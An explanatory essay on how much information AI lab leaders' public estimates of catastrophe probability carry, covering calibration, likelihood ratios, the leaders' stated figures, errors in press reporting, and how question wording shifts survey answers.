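# How much information is in AI leaders' public estimates of catastrophe probability

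## What does it mean for a risk estimate to carry information?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe for humanity. The figures that attract most attention come from AI leaders, meaning the chief executives, founders and chief scientists of frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable AI models). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, have all discussed this probability in public. Some gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 25%, while others said only that the chance is above zero.

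The term P(doom) began as shorthand on LessWrong, an online forum of the rationalist community, whose members discuss how to reason well and were early to worry about AI. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a 2009 comment. It spread widely only in 2023, when OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and prominent scientists began to warn the public about AI, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google that year. The term drew another burst of attention in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Soon afterward, the economics writer Harford (2026) called the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*.

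Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, takes it to mean extinction alone. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be existential in this sense even if most people survived it, but an estimate of extinction alone would leave it out. According to AISafety.info's explainer *What is "p(doom)"?*, some people also count only disasters before a date such as 2040, and some exclude disasters that humans cause by misusing AI. Comparing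 two people's numbers therefore may not show whether they disagree, unless both are estimating the same event over the same period and from the same causes.

### Probability as a degree of belief

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes something. It can't be calculated from past cases, the way an insurer can calculate the risk of a house fire, because AI has never wiped out humanity. Subjective probabilities are common outside AI. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* gives the example of the first heart transplant patient, whose surgeon told him that he had a 70% chance of survival. No similar operation had taken place, so the surgeon cannot have been reporting a success rate.

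The traditional interpretation treats a probability estimate as a willingness to bet at certain odds. Someone who believes that an event is 20% likely should regard 20 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists several problems with this definition, and two of them apply directly to p(doom). People may have reasons to bet in ways that misrepresent their opinions, and some events would make the winnings worthless. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. One way to avoid both problems is to treat the bet as imaginary and ask only which odds the person regards as fair, but then an outsider has no wager to inspect and has to rely on the person's word.

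A person's subjective probabilities have to be consistent with one another. For example, the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of no catastrophe must add up to 100%. A bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks such rules a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But consistency is a weak test, because someone who puts AI catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 99% can both pass it. To find out whose probabilities are accurate, we have to compare them with what happens.

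### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Calibration and resolution are separate measures of a forecaster's skill. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% probability, about 20% of them happen. Resolution is how well the forecaster separates events that happen from those that do not.

If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 10% chance and 10 of them happen, her calibration is perfect, because the events she rated at 10% happened 10% of the time. But her forecasts have no resolution, because she gave the same probability to the ten events that happened as to the ninety that didn't. Her forecasts therefore couldn't help anyone tell which ten to prepare for.

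*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score for rain forecasts that reflects both qualities. In its modern form, the Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. For the forecaster who always says 10%, each of the ten events that happened adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 to the total, and each of the other ninety adds (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. The total is 9, so the average over 100 events is 0.09.

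That looks like an excellent score for someone who cannot tell one event from another. The reason becomes visible once the score is split into parts, using a formula that *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives step by step:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + base rate × (1 − base rate)

The base rate is the share of all events that happen, here 0.1. Despite its name, reliability measures error. It is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, so a calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero. Resolution is the spread of those frequencies around the base rate. For the constant forecaster the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so her score comes entirely from the rarity of the events rather than from skill.

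A second forecaster assesses the same 100 events. He gives 20 of them a 40% chance each, and 8 of those happen. He gives the other 80 a 2.5% chance each, and 2 of those happen. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his Brier score is 0.0675, and someone with time to watch only 20 events could use his forecasts to catch 8 of the 10 that happen.

Calibration alone is thus poor evidence of expertise. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, draw on an earlier theorem showing that a weather forecaster can guarantee good calibration in the long run, whatever the weather, by following a mechanical procedure that uses none of her knowledge of weather. They conclude that experts should be judged by the Brier score instead.

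A forecast that never varies may still be useful to a listener who did not know the base rate. In Brier's own example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times. On the modern scale (his figures are double, because he added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain"), saying 20% every time would have scored 0.22, and saying the correct overall rate of 30% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.21. The actual forecasts scored much better, at 0.095, because they distinguished the occasions when rain was more likely from those when it was less likely.

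There is no such series of occasions for extinction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasting, as Harford describes it, is to tie each forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait, but this is little use for a forecast that everyone will die. Any other way of judging the leaders' calibration would depend on their record on other forecasts. Resolution, however, has a counterpart even for a single event, which is whether the leader would have named a different figure if the danger had been greater or smaller. A leader who would have said 10% in either case is in the same position as the forecaster who says 10% about everything.

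### Likelihood ratios and bits

The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of a piece of evidence, such as a statement, if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a woman looks at the sky each morning and takes an umbrella to work whenever she expects rain. She expects it on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry days. Her flatmate, who hasn't seen the sky, hears her take the umbrella. He is four times as likely to hear this on a wet day as on a dry one, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The University of Dundee's *Updating odds* gives a form of Bayes' rule in which the odds after the evidence equal the likelihood ratio times the odds before. If it rains on one day in five, he starts at odds of 1 to 4 for rain, and after hearing the umbrella he should be at 4 to 4, or 50%. If she took an umbrella every day, the ratio would be 1 and hearing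 her take it should not change his estimate.

Information is measured in bits. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, used the word for the amount that a device with two positions can store, and credited it to J. W. Tukey. Each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so finding one card among sixteen takes four bits, or four well-chosen yes-or-no questions. Evidence can be measured in bits too, by taking the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the number of 2s that must be multiplied together to reach that ratio. Teaching material from the University of Edinburgh uses a ratio of 8, whose logarithm is 3. The umbrella, with its ratio of 4, provides two bits, while an umbrella carried every day provides none because its ratio is 1.

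Bits in this sense measure how far the evidence moves the odds, not how certain the listener ends up. The flatmate in bed received two bits and went from fairly confident of a dry day to having no idea whether it would rain.

The same reasoning applies to a leader who says "20%". If the leader would be just as likely to say it in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, the figure carries zero bits about which world this is, even if it is frightening.

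### From the evidence to the listener

Information can be lost at each step between an AI leader's evidence and the public. The leader forms a belief from the evidence and states an estimate, a journalist reports the statement, and the public reads the report.

Leaders see unreleased models and internal test results, so they may well have better evidence than the public, but there is no accepted method for turning that evidence into a probability of catastrophe. Hinton told the BBC in 2026 that 10% was "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (quoted by Harford). According to the AISafety.info explainer, a person's figure may also drift with what is on their mind, even when they have learned nothing new.

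More information can be lost when the leader states the belief. The simplest cause is rounding, which can turn beliefs of 7% and 14% both into "10%". Speakers also have aims other than accuracy, and Harford mentions small talk, attention and reputation. He retells the story of Louis XI's astrologer. The king planned to execute him and, as a joke, asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, and was spared. His forecast showed that he wanted to live but gave no information about when he would die. In the AI industry, the pressure may be to understate the risk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). That is one former employee's account,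 but if he is right, some leaders' public estimates are lower than their private ones.

Press reports of that week's posts show how quickly an estimate can become vague or inaccurate when it is repeated. Hubinger had written "more than 10%" and "within the next decade". Scribner opened by saying that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance", which could also describe odds of one in a billion. Shendruk quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later gave his deadline as 2030, which shortens ten years to about four. Coxon's post had referred to the end of the decade, so Shendruk may have confused the two claims.

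Finally, the listener has to decide how far to trust the leader. Philosophers formalize complete trust as adopting the other person's probability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, if you regard a local weather forecaster as an expert and she gives rain a probability of 0.1, yours becomes 0.1 too. A listener may instead treat the statement as noise and keep their own estimate unchanged. Even complete trust can mislead a listener who takes "doom" to mean extinction when the leader meant something milder, because the listener then applies the leader's probability to a different event.

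Careful reading at a later link in the chain cannot recover information lost at an earlier one. Suppose the woman with the umbrella still judges the sky as well as before but has become absent-minded, so she takes the umbrella on 80% of the days when she expects rain and on 20% of the days when she does not. She now carries it on 68% of wet days and 32% of dry ones. The likelihood ratio has fallen from 4 to about 2.1, or from two bits to about 1.1.

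Her flatmate, like anyone who hears a p(doom), faces two questions. The first is what the number shows about the leader's belief, which depends on the wording of the question, on rounding, and on what the leader stands to gain or lose by the answer. The second is what that belief shows about the world, which depends on the leader's evidence and judgement. People who argue about p(doom) often answer one question as if it settled the other. Coxon insisted that the fears inside the labs were "not a marketing stunt". If true, this shows that the people there are sincere, but they could still be wrong. Hinton's complaint to CNN in August 2026 was about the second question. He said that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", which may be an honest report of a belief with little evidence behind it.

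## What have the leaders of AI labs said, and about which event?

Most published p(doom) figures come from a sentence or two in an interview. The speakers rarely defined the catastrophe or gave a date by which it might happen, and journalists have often supplied those details themselves. The table below gives the main statements, taken from the original source or one close to it. It includes two people who are not AI leaders, for comparison, because they were more precise than most of the leaders. Hubinger heads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

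| Speaker | Date | Figure | Event | Period and conditions | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2011 | maybe 5%, maybe 50% | human extinction | within about a year of human-level AI, if it is badly designed | reply to a written question |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%" | AI "will go wrong" | none stated | volunteered the number |
| Dario Amodei | October 2023 | 10–25% | catastrophe on the scale of civilization | none stated | podcast interview |
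| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | February 2024 | above zero | undefined | none stated | podcast interview |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | 10–20% | the end of humanity | none stated | conference discussion |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | June 2025 | "pretty high", no number | "underlying risk" | before humanity responds | reply to a request for his p(doom) |
| Ben Mann, Anthropic | July 2025 | 0–10% | existential or extremely bad outcome | none stated | podcast interview |
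| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none stated | reply to a request for his p(doom) |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July 2026 | "very low", no number | AI wipes out humanity | none stated | reply to a request for a percentage |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic staff | September 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | within ten years | volunteered on X |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | November 2026 | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | AI takeover | within a year; higher if labs race without precautions | podcast interview |

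### The leaders' own words

Amodei's estimates are among the most quoted. At a conference in July 2023, a journalist asked him whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist about AI. Oreskovic reported in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (2023) that Amodei guessed things would go really well but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". The journalist had not asked for a number, and Amodei did not say what going wrong would involve. Earlier in the conversation, he had sorted the dangers of AI into short-term ones such as bias and misinformation, medium-term ones such as people doing harm with more capable models, and long-term ones such as autonomous systems becoming hard to stop. He placed existential risk at the extreme end of the long-term group, but his estimate may have covered more than existential risk.

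Amodei's familiar range of 10 to 25% comes from a podcast interview that October, The Logan Bartlett Show's *EP 82* (2023). This time he described the event as something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. He included faults in the models, misuse by people or states, and conflict that AI might provoke. Someone who leaves out misuse would give a lower figure than Amodei even if the two agreed on how likely each kind of catastrophe is.

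In September 2025 Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of the news site Axios, asked Amodei on stage for his p(doom) number. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he replied that he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The two add up to 100%, leaving no probability for a middling outcome, such as a world that AI makes richer but much less equal. If Amodei was ignoring such outcomes, his 25% is only the share of extreme outcomes that are bad. If he was counting them as bad, the 25% includes much that few people would call doom. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay on AI's risks, Amodei (2026) urged readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI.

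At the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, in March 2024, Musk said there was some chance that AI would end humanity and that he probably agreed with Hinton, who put it at about 10% or 20%. Treating their estimates as independent therefore counts one opinion twice, at least in part. Journalists now report Musk's figure differently. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, writes that it "has hovered between 10% and 20%". Scribner gives around 20%, Axios "as high as 20%" and Shendruk 10 to 30%. None of them gives a date, so a reader can't tell whether Musk changed his mind or the reporters rounded differently.

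Altman and Hassabis have avoided numbers. Hassabis called the risk "worth researching really carefully" in a podcast interview in February 2024, and Altman called it "big enough to take seriously" in an interview in October 2025. People who compile lists of p(doom) values enter both men as ">0%". In July 2026 a reporter from the celebrity news site TMZ stopped Altman on Capitol Hill and asked him for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he called the odds "very low" but would not give a number or even a range. He added that anyone willing to do so must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future. A 1% chance of extinction could be both "very low" and "big enough to take seriously", and for some listeners so could a chance of one in ten thousand.

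In June 2025, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Pichai, whose company owns Google DeepMind, for his p(doom). Pichai said that he was optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he argued that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent a catastrophe. He was distinguishing the risk if nobody reacts from the overall risk, which most speakers don't do. The first can be high while the second is low. With invented numbers, if catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening when nobody reacts, and people had a 90% chance of reacting in time to prevent it, the overall risk would be 5%. Pichai gave neither number, so his answer does not reveal what he thinks the overall risk is.

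Legg's estimate is by far the oldest. In 2011, the year after he co-founded DeepMind, he answered a written question for LessWrong about the consequences of badly designed AI. He said the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI might be 5% or might be 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an existential or otherwise extremely bad outcome at 0 to 10% on a podcast in July 2025.

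### Two estimates with deadlines

Hubinger's post in support of Coxon was more specific than most of the leaders' statements because it named both an event and a period. He also made clear that the number was his personal view. But "more than 10%" is only a minimum, so his estimate could be 11% or 60%. He also did not say whether he was assuming that labs carry on as they are or that governments and companies respond to the danger.

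Christiano gave the newest figure on a podcast that Dwarkesh Patel published on 16 November 2026. He said that the risk of an AI takeover looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board. He also said that the risk is "significantly more than" 10% if developers race ahead without precautions, so his main figure seems to assume that they take some.

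Constantin's headline gives this as "about 10%", which is a natural reading but not the only one. Taken literally, Christiano's phrase rules out only values closer to 1% than to 10%. The dividing line is 5.5% on an ordinary scale, but a little over 3% on a scale of ratios, which suits small probabilities better (3% is about three times 1%, and 10% is about three times 3%). So someone who believed 5% might reasonably have said the same thing.

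Christiano had already described the danger in several other ways that autumn. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quoted a forecast from the same week, in which he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and says that "most people could die" as a result. A week before the podcast, at a lecture in Toronto, he called takeover a high risk within three years. These statements could all express the same belief, but a reader who saw only one might think he was describing a risk for next year, a risk for the next three years, or a near certainty that applies only if labs build a particular kind of system.

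The period an estimate covers matters at least as much as the percentage. A steady risk that adds up to 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. A risk of 10% every year adds up to about 65% over ten years, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Neither Hubinger nor Christiano claimed that the risk is steady, and both probably expect it to change as AI improves, so these calculations only illustrate how much two estimates of "10%" can differ.

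### One person, several probabilities

The event being estimated also matters, and the best example is a breakdown Christiano published in April 2023 after some listeners misinterpreted a few numbers he had given on a podcast. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI capable enough to make human labor obsolete, and "takeover" to mean a world governed by AI systems that do not share human values or care much about helping people.

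| Event | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build; 7% by smarter systems that AI builds later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths for other reasons; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

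Christiano's p(doom) was 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on the event. He held all three estimates at once, so the differences don't reflect a change in his optimism or evidence. Most of the gap between the lowest and highest comes from futures in which most people survive but humanity has lost control or ruined its prospects. By his numbers, half of all takeovers (11 of the 22 percentage points) leave most people alive, so "takeover" and "mass death" are not interchangeable.

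Christiano's ten-year period starts when someone builds powerful AI, not in 2023. Someone who expected powerful AI in 2027 and someone who expected it in 2070 could therefore both accept his 46% estimate but disagree sharply about the danger before 2040. His estimates also assumed that people would try to prevent a disaster. When a reader asked about a world that makes no such effort, Christiano raised the chance of takeover by human-built systems from 15% to about 50%. Removing that effort more than tripled his estimate, a bigger effect than changing the event. He thought the chance of takeover might eventually reach 80 or 90% if the neglect continued indefinitely.

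Christiano wrote that readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and that he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days, usually without having learned anything new. He did not recommend deferring even to the 15%, the only estimate with much connection to his work. Six days after he published the breakdown, *The Independent* ran a headline that called him the creator of ChatGPT and gave a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom". He had given roughly even odds, but for the broadest of his events. A reader who took "doom" to mean that everyone dies would have come away with a figure more than twice his estimate for that event.

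### Errors in transmission

Most statements lose some detail as people repeat them, and a few end up with the wrong number, date or speaker.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman said that his own p(doom) was about 10%, and Pichai never gave a number. Axios and the Argentine newspaper El Cronista both credited the 10% to Fridman, and El Cronista noted that Pichai did not specify a figure. But the maker of a search tool that indexes 392 podcast episodes later posted a summary of p(doom) estimates in which Pichai "also estimates ~10%". The post doesn't explain the mistake, which would be easy to make with a transcript that has Pichai's name at the top. Windows Central's headline changed Pichai's "underlying risk" to "the probability of AI causing existential doom", which he had said he was optimistic about.

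A widely used online table of p(doom) values correctly lists Legg's estimate as about 5 to 50%, but wrongly dates it to May 2025. The table's footnote cites the LessWrong interview, which TIME also places in 2011. May 2025 is when an editor of the table looked the interview up. Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, made the estimate more than a decade before ChatGPT existed, but a reader of the table would naturally assume he had already seen modern language models. The table also leaves out his conditions, so an answer about badly designed AI appears as a forecast about AI in general.

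Hubinger's post spread within a day, but some reports omitted or changed its details. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, kept both the "over" and the decade. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* left the decade out of the headline and the summary, where many readers stop. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped the "more than" and added that the risk applied "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not attached to his number. If 10% were the risk without safeguards, his overall estimate would be lower, because safeguards might be in place. Shendruk's "by 2030" instead implies a higher yearly risk, because the same 10% over about four years averages 2.6% a year, compared with roughly 1% over a decade.

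Axios changed the event when it reported Amodei's estimates. Amodei spoke of things going "really, really badly", but Axios, reporting the remark, explained p(doom) as the probability that things go south with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity". A few months earlier, Axios had cited Amodei's range of 10 to 25% alongside Musk's 20% and concluded that the makers of AI see a chance of 1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5, that it "wipes away our species". Amodei's range had covered several kinds of civilization-scale catastrophe, many of which people would survive. Christiano's breakdown gives a rough idea of the size of the error. If Amodei divided up his bad outcomes in the same proportions (20 points of mass death out of 46), his 25% would imply a chance of about 11% that most people die. Nobody else knows what proportions Amodei has in mind, and he may never have worked them out.

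Axios also wrote in September 2025 that Amodei had previously given a p(doom) of 25%. His earlier statement, from 2023, was a range with 25% at its upper end. Quoting only the top of the range makes it look as if he repeated his estimate in 2025, when he may have raised it. A year later, Shontell still gave the 2023 range as Amodei's p(doom), without the newer figure. These reports are poor evidence of whether his belief actually changed.

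### Which figures can be compared?

Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book on extinction risk, places the estimates on one axis from 0 to 100%. Its compilers grouped people by their reasoning about whether humans can control AI, not by the numbers alone. They advise caution in comparing the estimates directly because conditions, time horizons and definitions vary.

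Some estimates can still be compared despite these differences, because an event can't be more probable than a broader event that includes it. Anyone who gives human extinction within ten years a probability above 10% must also give more than 10% to an AI catastrophe of any kind at any time. The inference doesn't work in reverse. Amodei gives 25% to things going really badly. If that includes extinction, his probability of extinction is at most 25%, but it could be 15% or 1%. Their public statements therefore don't show whether he and Hubinger agree completely or are far apart.

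Altman and Hubinger very probably disagree. Both were talking about the death of everyone. Altman set no deadline, so his "very low" presumably covers the next ten years as well as later, and few people would call a risk above 10% very low. Altman and Musk very probably disagree too, though neither named a period and they could be thinking of different ones.

Mann and Amodei are the best pair to compare among the leaders who gave numbers. They co-founded the same company, spoke two months apart in 2025, and described extremely bad outcomes with no deadline. Mann's upper limit of 10% is less than half of Amodei's 25%. Part of the gap could come from wording, since Amodei's "really, really badly" covers more outcomes than Mann's existential risk.

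Comparing Christiano's estimate for the coming year with Hubinger's requires an assumption about what share of takeovers would kill most people. If the share is half, as Christiano's 2023 numbers imply, then his 10% risk of takeover means a 5% risk of mass death within a year. That is well above Hubinger's minimum, which works out to 1% a year, but Hubinger was talking about the death of every human and may believe a figure far higher than his minimum.

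The remaining statements don't belong on a common scale. A list that enters them as "5–50%" for Legg, "10%" for Pichai and ">0%" for Hassabis wrongly suggests that all three answered the same question. Legg's estimate is fifteen years old and applies only if someone builds human-level AI and builds it badly. Pichai described the danger before anyone responds to it, and the 10% was Fridman's figure. Hassabis named neither an event nor a number, and ">0%" is compatible with almost any belief about AI.

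## How much does the way of asking change the answer?

Two people who have the same event in mind may still give different probabilities if the question is worded differently. AI leaders have been asked about catastrophe in many different ways, on stage, on podcasts and, in Altman's case, by a celebrity reporter on Capitol Hill. How comparable their numbers are depends partly on how much the wording affects the answers.

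### Percentages and odds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. It also asked 912 college graduates some of the tournament's questions. The graduates were mostly from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute.

When the institute asked for percentages, the graduates' median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the tournament's experts, who gave 6% and 3%, and its superforecasters (people with top records in earlier tournaments), who gave 1% and 0.38%.

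In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first read ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a fair coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance that lightning kills a given person over a lifetime, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes a US president. The institute then asked them to estimate the chance of each catastrophe by filling in the X in "1-in-X". This time the median was 1 in 15 million for human extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

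Since 5% is 1 in 20, the estimate for extinction had shrunk by a factor of 750,000, and the AI estimate by a factor of 600,000. Taken literally, the new answers imply that humanity is less likely to die out this century than a given baby is to become president. A listener would need almost 20 bits of evidence to move from the first extinction estimate to the second, about ten times what the flatmate got from hearing the umbrella, but the graduates had received no evidence about extinction.

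The institute changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so its experiment can't show which change mattered. People mostly see odds used for lotteries and freak accidents, and percentages for elections and the weather, so the "1 in X" format may suggest a tiny number before they have thought about the question. Alternatively, the examples may have pulled answers toward the probabilities of rare events, or reminded people that a probability can be far below 1%. Separating the two effects would take at least two more groups, one that sees the examples but answers in percent and one that answers in odds without seeing them. It would also help to try examples of more likely events, such as a die landing on five.

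An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's own participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than the public. This is plausible, and it should apply to AI leaders too, most of whom have thought about the subject for years. But even a much smaller effect could matter. If odds and examples lowered the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by a factor of only 1,000, it would be about 1 in 260,000.

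### Four questions for AI researchers

The best evidence on how wording affects specialists' answers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

Each researcher received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The first was how likely progress in AI was to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second replaced progress in AI with a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the end of the first.

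In a separate question, the researchers had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The shares in the last column of the table come from the 2025 journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
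|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, one of five | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

The question about control produced the highest numbers in the table. Its answers should have been no higher than those to the basic question, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that large between the two means less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction (20.5% for the control question and 15.7% for the basic one).

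The deadline, by contrast, made little difference. Either most researchers expect any such catastrophe to happen within a century, or they paid little attention to the words "within the next 100 years". If they paid little attention, adding a deadline to an interview question about p(doom) may not change the answer much either.

These answers are much steadier than the graduates' were, with medians that differ by a factor of two at most. But Grace and her colleagues always asked for percentages, so they never tested the switch that had changed the graduates' answers so much.

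Grace and colleagues themselves have doubts about their respondents as forecasters. They point out that the respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that experts in other fields have often forecast badly. The respondents' answers also vary so widely that few can be close to the truth. On the basic extinction question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, nearly four times the median.

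Wording had much larger effects on questions about timing. One group of researchers estimated when machines would outperform people at every task, and their combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. Another group estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast gave even odds by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close together. However, the questions also differed in other ways, since only the first group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the second had to think about particular jobs beforehand.

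The survey researchers' forecasts changed even with whether they were asked for a year or a probability. They expected a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 17 years when they were given the probability and asked for the year, but within 34 years when they were given years and asked for probabilities.

### Does 5% mean 5%?

The institute's experiment suggests that some people who say 5% might have said something far smaller if prompted differently. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, a defense of the survey's methods, thinks this is unlikely to be a big problem for her results. She argues that someone whose real guess was 0.0001%, but who felt they had to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave much higher figures, and it is hard to read 50% as an attempt to express a minuscule risk. She adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the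 effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. If thinking about rare events lowered people's estimates, she would expect the opposite.

Grace's argument about whole numbers works well against the idea that people rounded up a tiny probability they had in mind, but less well if they had no probability in mind until they read the question. They would then have to construct an answer on the spot from what was in the question, so neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million would misreport a belief they already held. Her point about the researchers who had thought the most also has another possible explanation, since people who already find AI frightening may spend more time thinking about it.

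Grace also found that researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. As she argues, this shows that the result doesn't depend on worried researchers being keener to take the survey. But it also shows that people who had at most discussed the subject a few times would produce the same headline figure on their own. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys. Perhaps 5% is the figure numerate people give for a remote danger they can't rule out.

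Grace also concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. The question covers permanent disempowerment too, and some respondents wrote in about outcomes other than extinction.

Her team ran another round in 2024. In October 2025 she described the results as "coming soon", and Manifold's prediction market on them, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), was still unresolved in March 2026.

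*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reused the basic question in a smaller survey of people arriving at an event at Harvard. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean, and their median answer fell in the 40–60% range. The organizers had offered ranges instead of a blank space and added "unimpeded" to the question. They had also asked more than two years later, after much progress in AI, and the audience had chosen to come to an event about existential risk. Any of these differences could have raised the numbers. Only an experiment that assigns wordings at random, as Grace's did, can isolate the effect of wording.

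### Why wording changes probabilities

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. On their account, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. A description brings evidence to mind, and the strength of that evidence is its support. The judged probability is the support for the description divided by the total support for it and its alternative:

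P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Spelling out what a description includes, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking, usually raises the probability people assign to it because it reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked. In one of their experiments, students gave an average probability of 58% that a death was due to natural causes. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages totaled 73%.

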